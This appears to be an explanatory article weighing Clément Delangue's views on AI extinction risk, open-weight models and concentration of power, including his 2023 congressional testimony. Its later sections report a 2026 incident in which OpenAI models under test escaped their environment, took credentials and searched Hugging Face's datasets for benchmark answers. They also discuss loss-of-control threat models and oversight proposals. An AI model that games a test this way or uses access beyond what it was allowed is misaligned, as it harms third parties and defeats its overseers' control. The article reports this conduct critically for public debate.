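# Clément Delangue of Hugging Face on AI extinction risk and open models

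## Who Delangue is and what he told Congress in 2023

Clément Delangue is a French entrepreneur and the chief executive of Hugging Face, a New York company that runs the largest online platform for sharing AI models. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity near zero, describes some AI companies' warnings about it as marketing, and sees a greater danger in a few companies controlling the technology in secret. His company depends on models being shared freely, so his opinion serves its commercial interest. That is a reason to examine each of his arguments rather than accept them on his authority, though it doesn't make him wrong.

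Delangue founded Hugging Face in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. Its first product was a chatbot. Its business today is the Hub, a website where developers publish, download and fine-tune models (fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular job). SiliconANGLE reported that the Hub held more than 3 million public models and more than 1 million datasets in August 2026, and Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025. The company makes money from subscriptions, hosting for large firms and computing power. In June 2026 Delangue posted that revenue was running at more than $100 million a year while 97% of users stayed on the free service, according to The State of AI (2026). The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* (2026) put the revenue figure at $150 million in August, the month the chipmaker Nvidia reportedly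 agreed to buy the company.

### Open models, closed models and extinction

A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on data. The argument about openness is mostly about who gets the file. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers and lets others use it only through an interface (an API), if at all. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading example in 2023. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Strictly speaking, the developer of an open-source model also shares the code and enough about the training data for others to study the model and rebuild it. Delangue often says "open source" for both. He usually pairs it with "open science", which means publishing methods, data and results so that others can check and build on them. Some of his arguments depend only on papers being published, while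 others depend on the weights being released.

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. People who worry about this usually have one of two scenarios in mind. In one, somebody uses AI to build a terrible weapon, such as an engineered pathogen. In the other, a system more capable than its makers pursues aims they never intended, and they can't stop it.

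Open weights have both risks and benefits here. Once published, they are available to everyone, including would-be attackers, and nobody can recall them. A skilled user can also train away the guardrails that make a model refuse certain requests. But independent researchers can properly examine a model's inner workings only if they have the model, and that research is part of how anyone would learn to keep a powerful system under control.

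These worries reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On 22 June, Delangue was one of five witnesses at a hearing on AI and the national interest held by the science committee of the US House of Representatives.

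The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2023), the briefing paper for members, covers both subjects. It describes the pause letter in a short passage on "long-term risks", and one of its listed questions concerns the opportunities and risks of open-source AI.

### His case for openness

In the official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Delangue introduces himself as an immigrant who had arrived ten years earlier barely speaking English, and corrects the chairman for calling him "Dr.". Another witness, Shahin Farshchi, was a partner at Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's latest financing round.

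Prepared testimony is good evidence of the considered position a chief executive will defend in public. Delangue gave quite a few examples, and whether his position is right depends on them.

He began by telling the committee that most commercial AI companies were building on published papers such as *Attention Is All You Need*, and on free software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. In that 2017 paper, Google researchers described the transformer (the T in ChatGPT) for anyone to use. Delangue concluded that the United States led in AI because its researchers had shared their work, and that its lead was shrinking as they shared less.

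Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who generally supports open source, wasn't convinced. He said he had no quarrel with open research, but asked how a country could stay ahead if its rivals can copy everything. Delangue talked only about research papers in reply, which didn't answer the question. The history is strong evidence that published papers and shared tools sped the field up, but much weaker evidence about publishing the weights of the most capable models. OpenAI had drawn on the same open research but kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed, and GPT-4 was the leading model in June 2023.

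Delangue's safety argument in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) was that researchers with access to models and training data can audit them, find harmful material and test safeguards, whereas a fully closed system can hide illegal or harmful data from them. His best example was watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in machine-written text that software can later detect. Researchers at the University of Maryland had developed a watermark using OPT, a language model that Meta had released. The method slightly changes the probabilities with which the model picks each word, so it is far easier to develop with access to the model. Open weights did help safety research in this case, though the harm it addressed was undetected AI text.

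In Delangue's other example, Stanford researchers had graded AI developers against the draft of the European Union's AI Act. He said that many scored below 25%, including Anthropic, and that only BigScience, an open research project in which Hugging Face took part, scored above 75%. The result is less impressive than it sounds because much of what the draft required was disclosure, and a project that publishes nearly everything will do well on such a test. The score is of little use in judging how much damage someone could do by misusing the model.

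Delangue acknowledged that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and wrote that any system, open or closed, can be misused. His remedy was "ethical openness". Developers would document what a model is for and where it fails in a standard form called a model card, of which the Hub already had 250,000. They could release a model in stages or require people to apply for access. Users of the platform would help moderate it, and licences could forbid particular uses.

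These measures work well against carelessness but do much less against someone determined, because restricting access stops protecting a file once one approved person passes it on. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA model had leaked onto the internet within about a week of being offered to approved researchers.

The rest of his case was economic. He told the committee that some 15,000 organisations were building with models from the platform and had shared over 200,000 open models, 5,000 of them in the previous week. (The Hub has since grown about fifteenfold.) He mentioned marble cutters who used AI to identify material and a print shop that generated T-shirt designs. He thought most businesses would do better with small specialised models than with one enormous one, because a bank's customer chatbot, for example, doesn't need to discuss the meaning of life.

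In his written statement, Delangue described a field dominated by a few rich organisations that give little or no access to their newest systems. In his opening remarks, he argued that openness lets universities, nonprofits and policymakers "counterbalance the power of big private companies". He was therefore already worried in 2023 about concentration of power, with a few companies holding most of the capability, talent and wealth. He presented this as a matter of competition and outside scrutiny, and did not weigh it against extinction.

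His requests to Congress were modest. He wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that had written a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. He also wanted NIST to adapt the framework to particular kinds of system, such as language models. NIST published a version for generative AI in July 2024. Delangue also backed the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers public computing power and data, and asked that it include access to AI systems. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the resource in January 2024.

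### Risk, as three witnesses described it

The harms Delangue named were bias, misinformation, the use of copyrighted work without reward, carbon emissions, hidden illegal data and misuse by malicious actors. He neither mentioned nor dismissed extinction, catastrophe or humans losing control of AI in his written statement or spoken testimony.

Delangue's testimony is weak evidence of his views on extinction risk, because nobody asked him about it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, noted in her opening remarks that some people had posited "existential risks", but didn't pursue the subject. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, brought up *Terminator*, half in jest, and put his question to another witness. Delangue could have given the same testimony word for word whether he thought extinction was impossible or thought it was a serious possibility but off topic for a hearing about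 innovation.

Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, did talk about large-scale harm. He wanted the government to fund research into agents that would "persistently follow a set of values in all situations", which is close to what AI safety researchers call alignment. He also wanted safety tests before companies released large models, and a duty to report the biggest training runs, such as those above 10²⁶ computing operations. He suggested building controls into AI chips to stop anyone from developing large models without safeguards. He didn't use the word extinction, but he warned that one major accident could do to American AI what nuclear accidents had done to nuclear power.

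Matheny and Delangue disagreed most plainly over what the government should regulate. The chairman, Frank Lucas, asked each of them about it within a few minutes. Delangue compared AI to software and said the government should regulate its uses, in the sectors where the risks lie, rather than the general technology. Matheny had just said that for the largest models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", so somebody has to test the model itself. If a model can do many things that its developer hasn't thought of, rules for hospitals and banks will miss some of them. Delangue's comparison works for a program that does one job but is weakest for general-purpose models, which are the ones people have in mind when they worry about catastrophe.

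Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, then asked how to keep basic research open while limiting threats to national security. Matheny answered that people might misuse the largest models to develop cyber or biological weapons, or to run massive disinformation campaigns. He recommended mandatory red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its flaws, before anyone published such a model, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". Delangue added that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China.

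That may be true, but it addresses the drawbacks of restrictions, not whether a published model could help someone build a weapon or what anyone could do about it after publication. Matheny's proposal was also much narrower than secrecy. It covered only the very largest models and would have left nearly everything on the Hub alone. Delangue himself favoured risk evaluations and staged releases, so the two men differed mainly over whether the law should require developers to pass a test before releasing a model.

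McCormick put his *Terminator* question to Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist at Harvard who had led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics. She told him such scenarios were "very, very far" away, while an algorithm was already wrongly keeping people of colour off kidney transplant lists. Her view of extinction risk was probably closer to Delangue's current one than anyone else's in the room. Despite her doubts about such scenarios, she asked for far more government regulation than he did. In *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing of the House of Representatives*, Chowdhury (2023) proposed a new federal office for responsible technology and a global body with some power to enforce its decisions. She had earlier called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

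Her evidence also bears on his safety argument. She agreed with him that purely closed systems are irresponsible, because outsiders can't verify what the systems do. But she thought auditors could get the access they need through privacy-protecting technology, without the company giving the model away. At the time, she was helping to organise a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in which thousands of people would probe both open and closed models for flaws. If such approaches work, the need for outside checking is a reason to give outsiders access to a model, but that access doesn't have to include publishing the weights.

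Delangue could reasonably reply that a company that grants access can also withdraw it or limit what auditors see. Chowdhury herself complained that companies normally decide whether to release the results of red teaming. But nobody can shut an auditor out of a model that is already on the auditor's own computer, so open weights give auditors and everyone else a firmer guarantee of scrutiny than a company's permission does.

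### Formal positions after the hearing

In July 2023, Hugging Face commented on the EU's proposed AI Act in a joint paper with GitHub, Creative Commons and other organisations. Among other things, they asked the EU to exempt developers who share open components in public repositories from the Act's requirements. The EU granted part of this request in the law it adopted in 2024, which exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless a model poses what the law calls systemic risk.

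In September 2023 Delangue submitted a statement for the opening session of the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings between senators and outside experts. The senators who ran the forum published a nonbinding policy roadmap in May 2024.

For a while, Matheny's reporting idea got further in government than anything Delangue had asked for. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a year later Hugging Face sent the Commerce Department comments on a rule that would make such reports routine. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

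In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president, asked for comments on powerful AI models with widely available weights. Hugging Face responded in March. That July the agency recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but keep collecting evidence on the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

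## What he says about extinction, and the replies

Delangue has discussed extinction risk in interviews and posts, though nobody on the House committee asked him about it. Later in 2023, TIME asked him about the argument that advanced AI is easier to control when only a few large companies build it. He replied that the biggest risk is "to have power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few". He said that companies seek profit even when they mean well, and that regulators can't regulate what they can't see. He did not say in that reply how dangerous the technology itself might be.

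By the spring of 2026 Delangue was talking directly about people's fear of AI. He told the newsletter Turing Post that the field had a lot of "fear-based marketing", used because it sells. He sees AI as a new kind of software, "not Robocop", and thinks people lose their fear of it once they build something with it.

In June the US government was scrutinising Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding security holes. Delangue posted that concentration of power was the biggest risk in AI, and that the best marketing a company could get was a regulator treating its model as "too dangerous". On 29 June, in Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), the host asked him to explain the post about marketing. He said the big labs had been doing "doom marketing" for years, so it was fair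 for the government to demand more transparency from them.

Delangue gave his estimate of extinction risk at a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (IT之家, 2026), he put his p(doom) close to zero and said the main danger came from a few companies developing the most advanced models in secret.

He often makes four claims together:

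- AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction.
- Companies gain from warning that it might.
- Concentration of power is a greater danger, and makes other dangers worse.
- The rules that people propose against catastrophe would harm open science and small developers.

None of these claims follows from another, and Delangue has much better reasons for some than for others. A company can profit from a true warning, as smoke alarm makers do. Safety tests for large models could be worth having because of cyberattacks, even if extinction were practically impossible. If extinction were a real possibility, a particular law could still burden university labs without making anyone safer. And three companies could end up controlling AI whether or not any of them had ever advertised its dangers.

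### How close to zero?

He gives only brief reasons for his estimate. In Miami he said that many other things could destroy the world, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *O risco da IA para a humanidade é ‘próximo de zero’* (2026), a Brazilian report that draws on WIRED's coverage. That may be a reason to worry about those things too, but it doesn't lower the risk from AI, just as the possibility of nuclear war doesn't make an engineered pandemic less likely.

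Delangue gave more of an argument in his remark about Robocop, when he told Turing Post that AI is a tool and not "some self-conscious entity governing itself", and that its makers will keep pushing it in the right direction. If AI only did what people directed it to, they could misuse it but couldn't lose control of it. However, the researchers who fear losing control don't assume that AI will be conscious, only that its training may give it slightly wrong goals. A few months after that interview, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's own systems. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that no employee had directed them to. The incident was very far from extinction, but "tool" is a poor description of models that act this way.

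He had little to offer on misuse either. When the interviewer raised bioweapons, he answered with cybersecurity, where open-source developers can patch flaws quickly. Nobody can protect eight billion people against a new pathogen in a few days, so his answer did not address the kind of misuse most likely to kill on that scale.

Other people in the industry put the risk far higher. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that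 "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, also said that week that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave a talk at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He told his listeners that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026).

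Hubinger was answering Coxon, and Christiano was addressing a lecture audience. Their opinions oppose Delangue's but don't respond to his reasons. Still, they make it hard to claim that informed people take "close to zero" for granted.

The phrase also covers a wide range of probabilities. Plenty of people would describe both 0.01% and 1% as close to zero, though one is a hundred times the other. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, a 10% chance of it means 800 million expected deaths. A 1% chance means 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000, fewer than die on the world's roads in a year. Delangue's phrase also has no time limit, whereas Hubinger was talking about ten years.

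Even the lowest of those figures would justify some cheap precautions if they worked. The multiplication measures what is at stake, but not whether a law would reduce the probability of extinction, which it must do to save anyone.

It also depends entirely on the probability, which nobody has a sound method for estimating. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this criticism in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, and an astronomer can work out an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. But there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity to count, and no comparable theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgement, which is how Stanciuc describes Hubinger's number.

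People who are good at forecasting don't agree either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent track records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while specialists in AI risk gave 3%. Months of argument barely changed either group's estimates. If Delangue means something well under 1%, he is close to the forecasters, though the models of the past four years may have changed their views.

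The lack of a method counts against his figure as much as Hubinger's. If nobody can calculate the risk, then it is unknown, and "close to zero" is a much more confident answer. In June, Delangue told Bloomberg Technology that some of the risks were uncertain. He didn't say which ones, but if he meant the catastrophic ones too, it is hard to see how he became so sure by November.

### The doom marketing charge

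The charge has some merit, because warning that a model is dangerous also advertises that it is powerful, and customers pay for powerful models. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can secure their software. Delangue told Turing Post that within days of the announcement, companies connected with the project were emailing Hugging Face to offer commercial agreements. His account suggests that firms saw a sales opportunity in the announcement, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do.

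Other writers have suggested further motives. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) wrote that critics can reasonably accuse AI companies of shifting blame and seeking rules that suit themselves, and that a sense of doom helps Anthropic recruit. The column discloses that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complained that talk of an apocalypse distracts from data centres and military AI while executives get rich.

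Delangue's favourite example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019 because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. "And now we laugh about it," he said. OpenAI published the whole model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode is a reason to be sceptical when a company describes its latest product as too dangerous to release, but it is weak evidence about extinction, which OpenAI hadn't predicted.

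The charge also fits Hubinger's statement badly. Marketing would emphasize the danger of the model on sale, but Hubinger described the current risks as low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. And as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, he said openly that the company had no plan for the problem.

Many of the people who give these warnings have nothing to sell. Coxon left the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Newton pointed out that Hubinger gave much the same warning in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed. Hubinger worked at the time for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Delangue partly agrees, telling Turing Post that some of the people doing the marketing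 "genuinely believe that restricting access is important", though he thinks they are mistaken.

It is harder for the companies to explain why they keep building something they say could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the resignation by saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to carry on, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). Insincerity is one possible explanation. Coxon gave another, saying that researchers inside the labs see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. People who reason this way can be sincere about the danger, whether or not they are right to reason this way.

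A motive doesn't make a warning false. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety, and listeners have to rely on other evidence. The same reasoning applies to Delangue, who also has a commercial interest. Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying his company for $12.9 billion, a purchase that Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will ‘Remain an Open Platform’*, described as a bet on open models.

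### Is concentrated power worse?

Delangue makes a better case for worrying about concentration than against worrying about extinction. In Miami he said that the leading companies naturally come to monopolise talent, computing power and capabilities. He had told Turing Post that without open models only OpenAI, Anthropic and the big technology companies could do AI, and that they would capture all the value and create too few jobs to replace those that AI destroys. A business that rents a closed model also depends on a seller who can raise the price, withdraw the model or quietly change it. He has made similar arguments on podcasts. In Politico's *The Hugging Face case for open AI* he described open models as necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. In *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) he considered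 competition essential to the industry's future.

These are good reasons to fear concentration, but they don't show that it is a greater risk than extinction. That ranking depends on the near-zero estimate of extinction risk. If the true figure were 1%, concentration would have to do more harm than 80 million expected deaths to be the greater risk. It conceivably could, if a small group used AI to take permanent control of a country or the world. Permanent control of the whole world would itself count as an existential catastrophe. But in these interviews Delangue talks about jobs, competition and outside scrutiny, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of the harms are.

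He also believes that concentration makes other risks worse, because secrecy leaves defenders without tools that attackers may get hold of. This may well be true of cyberattacks. It adds little to his case on extinction, because he thinks that risk is almost zero, and multiplying it by ten would still leave it almost zero. People who put the risk of extinction at 10% have far more reason than he does to care whether secrecy increases it.

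Some of them share his suspicion of the companies. Coxon argued that private firms shouldn't be deciding on their own whether to build superintelligence, which is close to what Delangue told TIME in 2023. They disagree with him about the remedy. If the labs keep going because each is afraid of being overtaken, adding competitors makes it harder for anyone to slow down. Delangue could answer that most developers on his platform make small specialised models and aren't in that race. That is true, but the race depends on the few developers at the front, and Perrigo reported a widespread view that open models were only three to six months behind the closed ones.

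### Which rules, and for whom?

When Turing Post asked what concerned him most, Delangue named renewed lobbying in Washington against open source. He said he is allowed to write software and run it on his own computer, and asked why AI should be different. He made a more careful argument to Bloomberg Technology, saying that the big labs can afford lawyers and policy staff while startups and universities can't. He added that open models are mostly smaller and less capable, and that they are easier to test because the guardrails on a closed model hide what it can do.

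These are sensible grounds for exempting small developers from a rule, but much weaker grounds for exempting every open model. A law that covered only the largest models, as Jason Matheny proposed in 2023, would apply to a very capable open-weight model from a company the size of Meta or Alibaba, which has enough lawyers to handle compliance. The difference in capability is also temporary if open models reach today's frontier within months.

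The hardest proposal for him to accept is probably the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. According to Newton, it would forbid companies to develop superintelligence and would temporarily pause advanced AI development. How much it would hurt startups depends on what counts as advanced.

Some companies whose leaders have warned of extinction also defend open models. In late July, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo reported that OpenAI and Google added their names after its publication, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, which fits Delangue's suspicions better, but that doesn't mean it asked for a ban.

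Delangue is less hostile to regulation than his remarks about marketing suggest. At a 2023 hearing he told Congress to regulate the uses of AI and not the general technology. By June 2026 he thought it fair for the government to find out what the largest models can and can't do, which is much closer to what Matheny had asked for at the 2023 hearing.

In Miami he went further and called for a law against autonomous cyberattacks. He argued that they should be illegal, as other cyberattacks are, even when the AI agent responsible was only being tested and escaped its developer's control, because otherwise nobody would be held responsible for the damage. He had in mind an attack on his own company.

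## The July 2026 intrusion as a test of his argument

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Two of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to one of the tests, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws without help. OpenAI said the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

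Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It reported the incident to law enforcement and said it didn't know which model was behind it. On 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help revoking some credentials it had come across in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

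Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), a French report, put the attack's 17,600 actions within a few hours, while Delangue spoke of 17,000 in four and a half days. Delangue was right about the duration, as Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's systems. The report's figure of a few hours probably comes from the first disclosure, which gave the time Hugging Face took to analyse the attack in hours.

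According to Fortune (2026), that analysis got even more attention than the attack. Hugging Face wanted language models to read the attack logs and work out what the agents had touched. It first tried leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the guardrails couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. So the company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. (Delangue later said it was a version Nvidia had modified.) The work took hours instead of days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

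### The argument from asymmetry

On 2 August, Delangue argued on the CBS programme *Face the Nation* that the danger comes from powerful systems attacking while weak ones defend, and that the world is usually safer when the two sides are closer to equal (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Closed models had guardrails that stopped his staff from doing security work, so they needed a model they could run themselves. He called open models "the only way" for defenders to protect themselves in such cases.

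Hugging Face is more careful in its disclosure. It says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. The incident supports this advice.

The incident doesn't support the phrase "the only way". The company's alarm system, which uses a language model to sort real threats from noise, had already flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. GLM 5.2 helped them understand what had happened, including which credentials the agents had touched. That was very useful for deciding what to replace, but it didn't keep the agents out.

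Attackers can also download the same model. In July, before anyone knew of OpenAI's part, Hugging Face thought the intruder might be using either a closed model tricked past its guardrails or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Whether defenders gain more than attackers from a shared model depends on the circumstances. A company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it and fix what it finds. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and many hospitals and town councils take months to install an update. One successful log analysis can't settle which advantage matters more.

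The two sides didn't have equal models in July. Nobody outside OpenAI had the internal research model, while Hugging Face investigated the attack with a model that anyone could download. The public model was good enough, presumably because reading a log is easier than breaking into a company. If defenders can do this kind of work with models that are already public, that is a reason to keep those models available, but only a weak reason to publish the most powerful ones.

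Defenders also need hardware. One commenter on the disclosure pointed out that Hugging Face has chips to spare and asked whether a smaller victim could do the same. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers would be enough. Delangue has asked OpenAI to provide computing power for defenders, which would help with the cost.

Companies with closed models could also deal with the refusals by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the guardrails for them. Before July, Anthropic was already doing this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February. Hugging Face still ran into refusals when it needed help. Vetting works only for organisations that sign up before they are attacked, and they must then send their logs, including stolen passwords, to another company. In July, that could have been the company whose models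 were carrying out the attack. Delangue has a strong case here that defenders should keep at least one good model that nobody else can switch off.

He took the argument further at the UN Security Council on 23 September, where he spoke alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI". According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he meant the imbalance between attackers and weaker defenders, the power a handful of companies hold over everyone else, and the gap between the leading countries and all the others.

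The intrusion is some evidence that unequal power between companies is dangerous, because one of the richest AI developers harmed a much smaller firm and did not realise it until 20 July. It fits less easily with the claim that inequality between countries is dangerous. An American company investigated an American attack with a model that a Chinese developer had chosen to publish, and that developer may not publish its next model.

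### Holding models back, and the "kill switch" bill

Delangue also told CBS that the attack was a "really clear example" of why preventing the release of models doesn't work. The host, Margaret Brennan, had just described a US government policy of reviewing models for up to 30 days before companies release them. Such a review couldn't have stopped an attack that happened during testing, so he was right that keeping a model from the public doesn't make it harmless.

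But a precaution can fail against one danger and still be worth having against others. While a model stays on OpenAI's servers, one company has to contain it and can change its tests when something goes wrong. If OpenAI had published the research model, anyone could have used it against any target. When a virus escapes from a laboratory, people ask for safer laboratories rather than asking the laboratory to distribute samples of the virus so that the public can develop its own defences.

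The more natural lesson is that governments should pay attention to what companies do before release. Altman came close to this view at the Security Council, two months after OpenAI had failed to contain two of its own models. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

Brennan asked Delangue whether he wanted a bipartisan "kill switch" bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down or slow down models that are too dangerous. Delangue didn't say yes or no, but replied that concentrating capabilities behind closed doors "isn't really a solution", that these problems had happened with unreleased models, and that more people should have access so they can defend themselves.

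This would be a reasonable answer to a question about banning releases. But the bill, as Brennan described it, would give the government power over models that are already running, including ones the public has never seen, like the kind that caused the intrusion.

Delangue could have made a better objection, which is that a kill switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time. The last recovered action took place on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own models until a week later. No official could have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack it didn't know its models were carrying out. That delay is a reason to want better monitoring and faster disclosure as well.

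The bill would also work badly against the models that Hugging Face distributes. A government can order a developer to shut down its servers, but thousands of people may hold copies of an open-weight model and could keep running them. Delangue didn't discuss this on CBS. Anyone who wants a kill switch for the most dangerous models has to decide whether developers should be allowed to publish those models.

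### A mistake or a loss of control?

To many safety researchers, the intrusion looks like an early, small example of what they have been warning about. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to acquire resources and access, because they are useful for nearly everything. OpenAI's models had the goal of passing a test, and they took credentials and searched another company's data to achieve it.

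Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also called for governments to license the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Amodei told the same meeting that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, and named misuse and loss of control as the two main dangers.

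Delangue doesn't accept this reading. When Brennan asked whether the developers had lost control, he answered that engineers built the system and "engineers can make mistakes". He compared the system to a dishwasher, which people run without checking every step, and which causes problems if they put in the wrong product or it leaks. At the UN he warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human increase public fear, and in October he criticised a documentary for treating AI agents as persons.

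He has a point about the language. Newspapers wrote of agents going "rogue", which suggests malice, and there is no sign of any. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. Delangue is also right to focus on the engineers, who chose the tests and built the environment that failed.

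His explanation fits another incident even better. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during a security exercise run by Irregular, a testing company. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access but had misconfigured the environment. In one test, the made-up target happened to share its name with a real website. Models following their instructions could therefore reach a real target, much like putting the wrong product in the dishwasher.

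The dishwasher is a poor comparison for the attack on Hugging Face, though. A faulty dishwasher may flood the kitchen, but it doesn't break into a neighbour's house to get something it can use. OpenAI's agents chained together thousands of steps that no engineer had planned, and kept going for days. An engineer's mistake may have given them the chance, but it was so serious because the models could find and exploit it.

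So the two explanations are compatible. People who worry about losing control of AI generally expect it to happen through somebody's mistake, such as a badly chosen goal or a weak barrier. They fear that as systems become more capable, similar mistakes will do more damage and be harder to undo. Delangue's objection to treating agents as persons doesn't defeat this argument, because it can be made entirely in terms of software that developers trained to score well and that then did things they hadn't allowed.

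The intrusion is nevertheless weak evidence about extinction. It shows that current models sometimes act outside their developer's control without the developer noticing. To kill everyone, a system would also have to gain far more power than these agents had and keep it despite human resistance. Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems within a few days. Delangue could accept everything that safety researchers concluded from the July intrusion and still put his p(doom) close to zero, as he did in November. But he would need to explain why no system will gain and keep that much power, and his remark about the dishwasher doesn't explain it.

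### Agent traces and the law

Delangue's most useful proposal, which would help to settle this kind of dispute, is to let outsiders see an AI agent's traces after an attack. A trace is a record of what engineers asked the agent to do and each step it then took. He told CBS that outsiders should have this access so that they can work out whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI itself was at fault. At the UN he suggested making it mandatory to share the traces in full.

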